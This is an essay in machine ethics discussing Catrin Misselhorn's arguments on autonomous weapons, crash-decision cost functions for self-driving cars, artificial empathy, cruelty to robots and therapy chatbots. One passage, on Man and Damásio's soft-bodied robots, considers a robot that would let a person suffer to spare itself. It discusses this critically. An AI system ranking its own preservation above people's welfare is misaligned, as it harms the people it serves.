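In a 2016 book, Leveringhaus makes a different argument against autonomous weapons, based on the value of human agency. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, in which a soldier has a naked enemy in his sights. The laws of war allow the soldier to shoot, but he may find he can't, because the man is no direct threat and looks more like a fellow human being than an enemy. A machine would kill the man without hesitation. Leveringhaus thinks the ability to spare someone out of compassion or mercy has value in itself. The weapon's programmers may have this ability too, but they can no longer use it once the weapon has found its target.

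An engineer could add a rule to spare naked soldiers, but it wouldn't protect a man who is fully dressed and weeping. More rules would cover more cases, though Leveringhaus could answer that a machine following them still isn't showing mercy. A more serious difficulty is that the freedom that lets a soldier spare someone he is allowed to kill also lets him kill someone he is obliged to spare. Arkin wants to replace soldiers because of such atrocities.

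Misselhorn also objects that the argument from agency works only if soldiers have no moral duty to kill. If they have a strict duty to kill, the ability to do otherwise is only the ability to do wrong, and it has no value. Leveringhaus himself doesn't think it would be right to let a bank robber escape with a hostage out of pity for the robber. He treats the case as self-defence extended to another person. Misselhorn says that people may choose not to defend themselves, but it is much less clear that they may give up someone else's life out of compassion for the attacker.

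### Is there a duty to kill in war?

Misselhorn argues that they have none. She regards this as the decisive argument against autonomous weapons.

She begins with Arkin's own standard that a weapon may kill only where killing is obligatory, not merely permissible. The laws of war don't impose such an obligation, but only suspend the general prohibition on killing in certain situations. Arkin seems to think that a permissible killing becomes a duty when it is also a military necessity, and he gives the example of attacking an enemy convoy. Misselhorn replies that one convoy will hardly decide a war, and that whether attacking it is necessary depends on factors such as the chance of success. Arkin himself distinguishes five degrees of necessity. She argues that if necessity created a duty, the duty would have to come in degrees too, but duties are strict and unconditional.

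If she is right, killing in war may be permitted but is never a duty. This supports Leveringhaus, since a soldier who shows mercy never fails in a duty by doing so. It also supports Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible, because somebody must have chosen to kill without being obliged to, and that person has to answer for the choice.

Misselhorn's argument is also open to challenge, though most published replies concern Sparrow's. Her case against Leveringhaus relies on the claim that there is strong moral pressure to kill a hostage-taker when nothing else will save the hostage. Similar situations occur in war. Suppose a gunman is about to shoot the inhabitants of a village, and a soldier can stop him only by killing him, at no risk to himself. If the pressure to kill amounts to a duty in the bank case, it is hard to see why it wouldn't in the village. Misselhorn could reply that the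 soldier's duty is to protect the villagers, not to kill, but here he can't do one without the other. If he does have a duty to kill, her argument would not apply to a weapon that fired only at people who were attacking civilians.

Her point about degrees is also weaker than it looks. Duties can differ in strength, as Ross's prima facie duties do. Even a strict duty can depend on something that comes in degrees. For example, the danger to a swimmer may increase gradually, but at some point a lifeguard must go in. Similarly, an attack could become obligatory above a certain level of military necessity.

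For most of her purposes, Misselhorn could drop the claim about degrees and argue only that an ordinary military advantage, such as destroying one convoy among many, is too small to oblige anyone to kill. That argument is plausible and applies to a large share of the attacks for which armies might want autonomous weapons, but it doesn't support a ban without exceptions.

### When does the commander decide?

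Even if every killing is optional, Misselhorn has to show that a human must decide at the time of the attack. A commander who orders a weapon to destroy any tank in a valley before dusk has made a choice and can answer for it. In *Roboterethik*, Misselhorn says that a human should always make the decision to kill a particular person. But an artillery officer who shells a position doesn't choose particular people either. If that were her objection, it would also apply to much of conventional warfare.

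Misselhorn's best reply comes from her theory of agency. An autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its target much as a chess program chooses its move, so the choice isn't simply the commander's. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a 2025 commentary, reports that Kevin Jon Heller considers it a misuse of words to say that autonomous weapons make decisions. It replies that even if machines don't decide as people do, they change the role of the people who do. Sparrow faced a similar problem when he later argued that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He concedes in *Robots and respect* that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which its commanders kill, then whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

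*Autonomous Killer Drones* reaches Misselhorn's conclusion more directly, from the principle that only those capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. Killer robots seem to lack this capability, so they shouldn't make decisions about life and death, whether or not anyone ever has a duty to kill. Misselhorn can't adopt this principle because it would also prohibit her care robot from weighing its user's privacy against the user's health. She needs an argument that applies to killing in particular, so she relies heavily on her claim about duty.

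Governments have so far agreed to much less than she asks for. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states at a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 decided to draw up a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead, so a single country can still block the result.

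If the drafters require human control, they can use Misselhorn's criticism of Arkin to tell whether the control is real. The operator would need information from a source other than the weapon, and enough time to use it. Kunkel quotes a similar standard from Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who say it is not enough to press a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without a clear understanding of the situation. Such a rule would remove part of the attraction of autonomous weapons for armies, which is that they react faster than people can think.

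### Whom should a self-driving car hit?

Misselhorn extends her argument to self-driving cars. A manufacturer that wants the best outcome in unavoidable crashes needs a cost function, which assigns a number to each possible harm so that the car can choose the lowest total. Misselhorn compares designing this function to choosing targets for a weapon, because the function determines in advance whom the car will injure or kill.

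In one of her examples, engineers determine who a car will hit when they choose its cost function. The car can't stop and must hit one of two groups. The first group is two elderly men, two elderly women and a dog. Both women would die, and the men and the dog would be badly hurt. The second group is a young woman and two small children. One child would die, and the other two people would be badly hurt. If the cost function counts deaths, the car hits the second group, because one person dies instead of two. Another function might count lost years of life. If the two women could each expect ten more years and the child seventy-five, 20 years would be lost by hitting the first group and 75 by hitting the second, so the car would hit the first group.

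A driver who swerved to save a child and hit an old woman instead might be making an understandable personal choice, but Misselhorn says a law requiring every car to do the same would seem to be age discrimination. She also objects to the suggestion that the car should choose at random, because one option may be morally better in the particular situation even if that doesn't follow from a general rule, and because a random choice doesn't properly respect the unique value of a human life. The second objection is debatable, since choosing at random could also be a way of counting everyone's life equally.

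She mainly argues that a cost function presupposes a duty to injure or kill innocent people when this prevents something worse. German law doesn't clearly recognise such a duty. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, even if terrorists mean to use it as a weapon, because doing so would violate the passengers' dignity. The legal scholar Eric Hilgendorf has suggested that wrongs come in degrees. On his view, killing innocent people remains unlawful, but there is a duty to kill as few people as possible.

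Misselhorn replies that people have a right to defend themselves against a wrong. If a car had a duty to steer into one pedestrian to save five, that pedestrian would have a right to stop it. One party would then have a duty to do what another had a right to prevent, which she thinks fits badly with the idea that duties are unconditional and hold for everyone. But duties and rights conflict in this way in ordinary life. For example, a defence lawyer has a duty to try to get her client acquitted, and the prosecutor has a right to prevent it.

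Another difference between weapons and cars also weakens the comparison. A commander can keep the decision to kill with humans by not sending the weapon. But a car that is about to crash will hit someone whatever its makers do, and no human has time to decide. Even if the makers refuse to rank the possible victims and program the car simply to brake in its lane, that rule will determine who gets hurt. They can still avoid sorting people by age or other personal features, and Misselhorn's objection is strongest against such sorting.

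Misselhorn wants generally binding rules for cars, not a separate profile for each owner, because a car endangers people besides its owner. She says in DWIH New York's *An Interview with Dr. Catrin Misselhorn* that she is confident democracies can agree on such rules despite their moral disagreements, as Germany has done with abortion and assisted dying. Elsewhere she notes a difficulty with these examples, which is that abortion laws set limits and leave the decision to the person concerned, while a rule for cars would have to determine what happens in a crash.

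### Does anyone have to build these machines?

Some machine ethicists argue that moral machines are inevitable because autonomous systems will face moral decisions, sometimes with no person there to make them. Misselhorn agrees only that if people use autonomous machines in some area, those machines will need moral capacities. People can still decide not to use them there. For example, an army that doesn't want a machine to choose whom to kill can do without autonomous weapons.

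The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins have criticised the usual reasons for building moral machines, including inevitability, safety and the prevention of misuse. They argue that machine ethicists must show why anyone needs such machines. Misselhorn shares several of their doubts. Safety is only one value among others, as the care robot shows, and machines that prevent misuse can also do harm. She imagines a woman who has had a few drinks at home and has to flee from a violent partner, but her car won't start because it detects alcohol on her breath. An override would help her, but every other drunk driver could use it too, so the device would lose its purpose.

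Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on selling moral machines, which would let academic research continue while protecting the public. Misselhorn calls this at least reasonable as long as there are no good answers to the objections, but she sees two loopholes. A company could sell a self-driving car that makes moral decisions without advertising it as a moral machine, and its algorithms might be a trade secret. The decisions might also be hidden in technical settings. For instance, a car that puts its passengers' safety first may shift the risk onto cyclists, even if nobody at the company described this as a moral choice. A moratorium would therefore need a rule requiring companies to disclose how their machines distribute risk.

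## What is artificial empathy, and can it replace the human kind?

Artificial empathy is a machine's capacity to detect a person's feelings and respond as an empathetic person would, whether or not the machine feels anything. Without it, a care robot could know exactly how its user ranks privacy and health and still not notice that she is frightened. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Empathie* (Misselhorn 2021) discusses two systems designed for this, one for elderly care and one for clinical psychology. Misselhorn says that users experience both as empathetic, but that neither system feels empathy.

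### Reading faces, voices and text

The work of the psychologist Paul Ekman helped inspire face-reading software. He held that people in every culture recognise the facial expressions of a few basic emotions (at first fear, joy, anger, sadness, surprise and disgust). In the 1970s he and Wallace Friesen began to develop a coding system that numbers the visible movements of the face. The expression of joy, for example, combines raised cheeks (unit 6) with raised corners of the mouth (unit 12). Software can look for such combinations, or learn from photographs that people have labelled with emotions. Programs that analyse voices use features such as pitch and tempo, and programs that analyse text use word choice.

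Ekman also claimed that expressions lasting a fraction of a second reveal feelings people are trying to hide, and he has worked with American security agencies that want to spot terrorists this way. *Normative Issues of Affective Computing* lists other uses, including depression detection, advertising and controversial interview programs in migration control.

Misselhorn holds that an emotion is about something and evaluates it in a particular way. This suggests that a camera will miss part of the emotion. When Germany goes out of the World Cup early, one fan sees a loss and is sad, while another sees an embarrassment and is ashamed. She argues that even the inner feeling isn't enough to tell sadness from shame here, and a camera records only the face. Fear of a stock-market crash may have no typical expression. Text is more informative in this respect, because people often write down what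 they are upset about.

Misselhorn also has ethical objections. In *Wir brauchen ein Subjekt als Gegenüber* ("We need a subject facing us"), Heinicke (2024) interviewed her for a German psychotherapists' association and asked about using AI for diagnosis. Misselhorn answered that emotion recognition intrudes on the most intimate part of a person's life. A patient also has his own description of his situation, and anyone who confronts him with a machine's diagnosis and tells him how he really feels is treating him like a machine.

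People are sometimes wrong about their own feelings, and therapists have always contradicted patients. A man who denies being angry while gripping the arms of his chair may learn something from a therapist who points it out. But he can ask her why she thinks so, and she can change her mind. The software has only compared his face with other people's faces. Misselhorn's objection is strong if the therapist treats the software's result as final, but much weaker if she takes it as a reason to ask another question.

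Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban concerns biometric data such as faces and voices, so on the European Commission's reading it doesn't cover software that infers a worker's mood only from the wording of her emails. The Act classes most other emotion recognition as high-risk but doesn't forbid it. A clinic may, for example, use a camera to look for depression, which is the kind of use Misselhorn criticised in the interview.

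### Three conditions for empathy

In a chapter of Tamborini's *Die Philosophie der Bio-Robotik* (2024), a collection on robots modelled on living things, Misselhorn sets three conditions for empathy:

- Congruence: the empathetic person feels what the other person feels.
- Asymmetry: she has the feeling only because the other person has it, and it fits the other's situation better than her own.
- Other-awareness: she is at least dimly aware that the feeling is someone else's.

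Someone may understand that a friend is sad about his torn trousers without feeling sad herself, so congruence is missing. Two parents delighted by their child's progress feel the same thing, but neither feels it because the other does. A small child who cries because another child is crying has merely caught the other's feeling.

In *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, published in The Conversation, Misselhorn argues that machines fail the first condition because they don't know what it is like to feel anything, so there is no need to consider the other two. Machines can recognise emotions and imitate empathy, which reminds her of the popular idea of a psychopath, except that a machine's designers choose what it uses these skills for.

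A machine could meet all three conditions in a purely functional sense. It might have an internal state that works like the user's distress, arises only because she is distressed, and is labeled as her distress. This would be empathy in the same sense that Misselhorn thinks machines can have quasi-beliefs.

She uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block to show what would still be missing. Suppose scientists know what every neuron in the brain does, and everyone in China agrees to play one neuron, phoning other people according to a handbook. Some of the phones are connected to a robot body. When something damages the robot, the calls follow the same pattern as the signals in an injured person's brain, and the robot pulls its arm away. Individual people may be bored or have headaches, but the nation as a whole doesn't seem to be in pain. If so, copying the function of pain does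 not produce the feeling. Daniel Dennett, however, sees no reason to deny that the whole system is conscious.

Misselhorn adds that feelings may do something nothing else can. For example, they let an animal put up with some pain for a larger gain, where a reflex would make it pull back. She infers that empathy without feeling would probably work less well in social life. Chatbots have made this harder to believe, because they respond flexibly to new situations, and she mentions studies in which people found ChatGPT more empathetic than medical staff in certain situations. Unless such systems feel something, much empathetic behaviour evidently doesn't require feeling, so she needs some other reason to care whether the listener feels anything.

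### Robots that register pain

Some researchers hope to give machines real feelings by making them more like organisms. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damásio propose building robots from soft, vulnerable materials. These robots would have to keep themselves in balance, as a body does when hunger makes it look for food. Whatever restored the balance would count as a reward, and whatever disturbed it as a punishment. To stop such a robot from putting its own survival before people's welfare, Man and Damásio would also make it share people's good and bad feelings, though less strongly than it feels its own.

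Misselhorn thinks this would be emotional contagion, since the robot wouldn't know that the distress was someone else's. Helping others only to feel better is not a moral motive either. The weighting also favours the robot. If it felt human pain at half strength, for example, it would let a person suffer 15 units of harm to spare itself 10, because the 15 would count as only 7.5. Man and Damásio leave open whether their robot would be conscious.

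Other researchers work with living tissue. They have built xenobots, which are clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre across. A computer program tried out combinations of two cell types over about a hundred simulated generations, and the researchers built the most promising designs from real cells. Precursors of heart muscle cells make the clumps move by pulsing. Misselhorn denies that xenobots are living beings in the full sense, because they don't look for food, respond to stimuli, grow or reproduce. Her claim about reproduction needs some qualification, because in 2021 their makers reported xenobots that swept loose cells together into new xenobots. She concludes that if consciousness requires life, xenobots are still a long way from being conscious.

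An artificial organism that could suffer would have a moral status at least comparable to an animal's, whatever people wanted it for. Misselhorn therefore sees ethical reasons for a moratorium on making artificial organisms with conscious experience. Samuel and Schmiljun, who reviewed her 2021 book for the journal *AI & Society*, conclude that anyone who creates artificial life should be prepared to treat it with respect and no longer as an object. That may be hard to combine with building it to look after people, because a machine that could really feel for a patient would also have interests of its own and might not want to do this work.

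### Why a doll is charming and an android eerie

People feel for machines even though they know the machines feel nothing. The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people feel more warmth towards a robot the more human it looks, until it looks almost human and they suddenly find it eerie. He called this drop in warmth the uncanny valley. Misselhorn (2009), in *Empathy with Inanimate Objects and the Uncanny Valley*, tries to explain both the warmth and the drop.

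Nobody believes that a doll is happy, so empathy with it can't depend on such a belief. Misselhorn's explanation is what she calls imaginative perception. In Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, Scottie dresses Judy up as Madeleine, a woman he thinks is dead. He knows he is looking at Judy, but it feels somewhat like looking at Madeleine and stirs the emotions he had for her. Empathy with a doll works in a similar way:

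1. The doll's face has features of a human face and triggers the viewer's concept of one.
2. The viewer doesn't apply the concept, because she still sees a doll, but it changes how seeing the doll feels.
3. Seeing the doll smile then feels a little like seeing a person smile, which can make people happy before they form any belief about that person.

The effect is stronger the more human features there are, and the more typical and striking they are.

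When a viewer sees an almost human figure, the concept of a person becomes so active that she is about to apply it. Then she notices that the figure isn't a person and the concept switches off, but the same features trigger it again. Misselhorn compares this rapid alternation to a radio that keeps losing its station. The alternation alone doesn't explain the eeriness, since a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit also alternates and nobody finds it creepy. Misselhorn suggests that perceiving a person includes a sense that something is alive. This sense comes and goes with the concept, so the figure seems alive one moment and dead the next.

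The experiments she discusses don't settle whether Mori's curve is right. The roboticist David Hanson morphed a picture of a robot into a picture of a man and found an uncanny valley. The valley disappeared when he made the intermediate pictures more attractive by adding a doll like Barbie's partner Ken. Misselhorn replies that his second series jumps from the doll to something very human and so skips the critical stage. Another study used 14 video clips of robots and found no single valley. Her theory can accommodate this, because human likeness depends on several features that can offset one another, but that also makes the theory hard to refute. She also suggests that people's eye movements should become incoherent when they look at an uncanny figure, and checking this would be a better test.

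In the 2021 book, Misselhorn compares empathy with robots to an optical illusion. That may be a better description than imagination, because people can usually stop imagining something when they want to, but two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

### Is it wrong to kick a robot?

When vandals in Philadelphia destroyed HitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in 2015, many people reacted as though someone had hurt a traveller. Misselhorn discusses such cases in the paper *Is Empathy with Robots Morally Relevant?* and, more briefly, in The Conversation. There she argues that robots resembling people or animals arouse empathy in ways people can't consciously control. Empathy may not be strictly necessary for morality, but it is an important source of moral judgment, motivation and development. Habitually abusing such robots is wrong because it damages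 the abuser's capacity for empathy, although the robot has no moral claim against anyone. Kant similarly argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

The claim about damage is empirical, and her article cites no study for it. Millions of people shoot lifelike figures in video games without any obvious loss of sympathy for real victims. A robot that whimpers in the same room may affect people more than a figure on a screen, but that would need evidence. The argument also makes the wrong depend on appearances, since it would be wrong to kick a whimpering robot dog but not the same machine in a plain box. Misselhorn can accept this, because in her view the robot has no moral claims in either case.

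Misselhorn's position would be useful if AI systems began to claim that they suffer. Suleyman, in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, expects that they will do so believably and that many people will then campaign for their rights, which he fears will divide society. Misselhorn's argument against cruelty to such systems doesn't require granting them rights, which she considers premature. She also wants people to think carefully about where, if anywhere, they want robots that evoke empathy.

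In *Why Care About Robots* (2018), Mark Coeckelbergh, who criticised the wish to depend on machines instead of people, questions the habit of deciding a robot's moral standing from a distance, by listing its properties. He recommends first trying to understand how people and robots relate to each other, because he sees ethics as always relational and historical. On such a view, people's attachment to HitchBOT could contribute to its moral standing, whereas for Misselhorn the attachment is only a fact about the people.

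A relational view fits the common feeling that the vandals wronged HitchBOT itself. But if moral standing depends on relationships, a company could raise its robot's standing by giving it bigger eyes, and an animal nobody cares about might get less protection than a popular toy. Misselhorn avoids both results because she bases a being's moral claims on its capacity to suffer, whether or not anyone is fond of it.

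### Confiding in a machine

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, coined the term "relational artifact" for a machine that simulates emotional or social interaction. Such a machine takes the initiative, seems to have moods, and may express needs and react to how people respond, whereas a teddy bear passively receives whatever feelings a child projects onto it.

Misselhorn argues that such a machine can't be a real friend or partner because it can't give recognition. In close relationships, each person needs someone who perceives who they are and cares about their needs, feelings and thoughts. Anyone who gives a lonely person a machine in place of human company assumes that it doesn't matter whether somebody really listens to them, and so treats them as an object. Misselhorn thinks that people who confide in a machine do the same to themselves, by treating their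 own suffering as unworthy of the attention of someone who could understand it.

Her criticism of those who provide the machine is more convincing than her criticism of the user. People have long confided in diaries, which don't understand them either, and we don't usually think that diarists treat themselves as objects. Unlike a diary, a chatbot gives the impression of listening, but that difference concerns deception, not self-respect. Someone who writes to a chatbot at three in the morning because her friends are asleep hasn't given up her claim to be heard. Misselhorn's argument applies better to a person who has stopped expecting anyone to listen.

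Therapy is a special case because patients don't have to care about their therapist's needs. Misselhorn told Heinicke that one-sided recognition is still essential. Even in classical psychoanalysis, where the analyst holds back a great deal, somebody has to perceive the patient's suffering as suffering. She therefore opposes therapy apps that work without a human therapist. The proposal to use them only for mild conditions doesn't reassure her, because what looks like a phobia may turn out to be depression. And if an app makes someone worse, there may be nobody responsible, as with the weapons discussed earlier.

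She also considers simulated feeling manipulative, even when it benefits the patient. An app could use neutral language to suggest a walk. But if it has to seem compassionate to work, it exploits a reaction that patients can't switch off by remembering that it has no feelings. *In praise of empathic AI*, which takes a more favourable view, reports that ChatGPT expressed sorrow at people's worries while stating that it can't share feelings as humans do. On Misselhorn's view, such a disclaimer would not help much.

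But films also make people cry over events they know never happened, and audiences don't usually complain of manipulation. Whether an effect is manipulative depends on whether people have agreed to it and whose purposes it serves. Her best example is the companion app Replika, which she says tries to force users into an attachment, and which charges for certain functions, including erotic ones. That is manipulative in a way that a plainly labelled app in a public clinic need not be.

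### What chatbot trials can test

Misselhorn said in the interview that, as a philosopher, she can't judge how well therapies work. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks, while the others stayed on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists.

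This is good evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms, at least compared with no treatment. It doesn't show that a chatbot works as well as a therapist, because no group in the study saw a therapist. The researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so Therabot wasn't quite the unaccompanied app that Misselhorn opposes.

The evidence on everyday use is less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

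Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, came closer to testing recognition. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI system wrote replies to people's emotional experiences, and the researchers told participants that the replies came from either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. So people seem to want empathy from someone who actually feels something, as Misselhorn says they need.

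The participants who felt best understood were mistaken, since no human had written to them. Questionnaires measure whether people feel recognised, not whether they are. If Misselhorn is right that people have a moral claim to a human listener, a patient could recover completely with an app and still not have received what she was owed. No trial could refute that claim, but trials do show how acting on it might harm patients. For someone who would otherwise wait months for treatment, a ban on unaccompanied apps could mean months of avoidable depression. Misselhorn warns that technical fixes distract people from the social causes of loneliness and mental illness. That is a good reason to address those causes, but it doesn't help patients who are waiting for treatment now.
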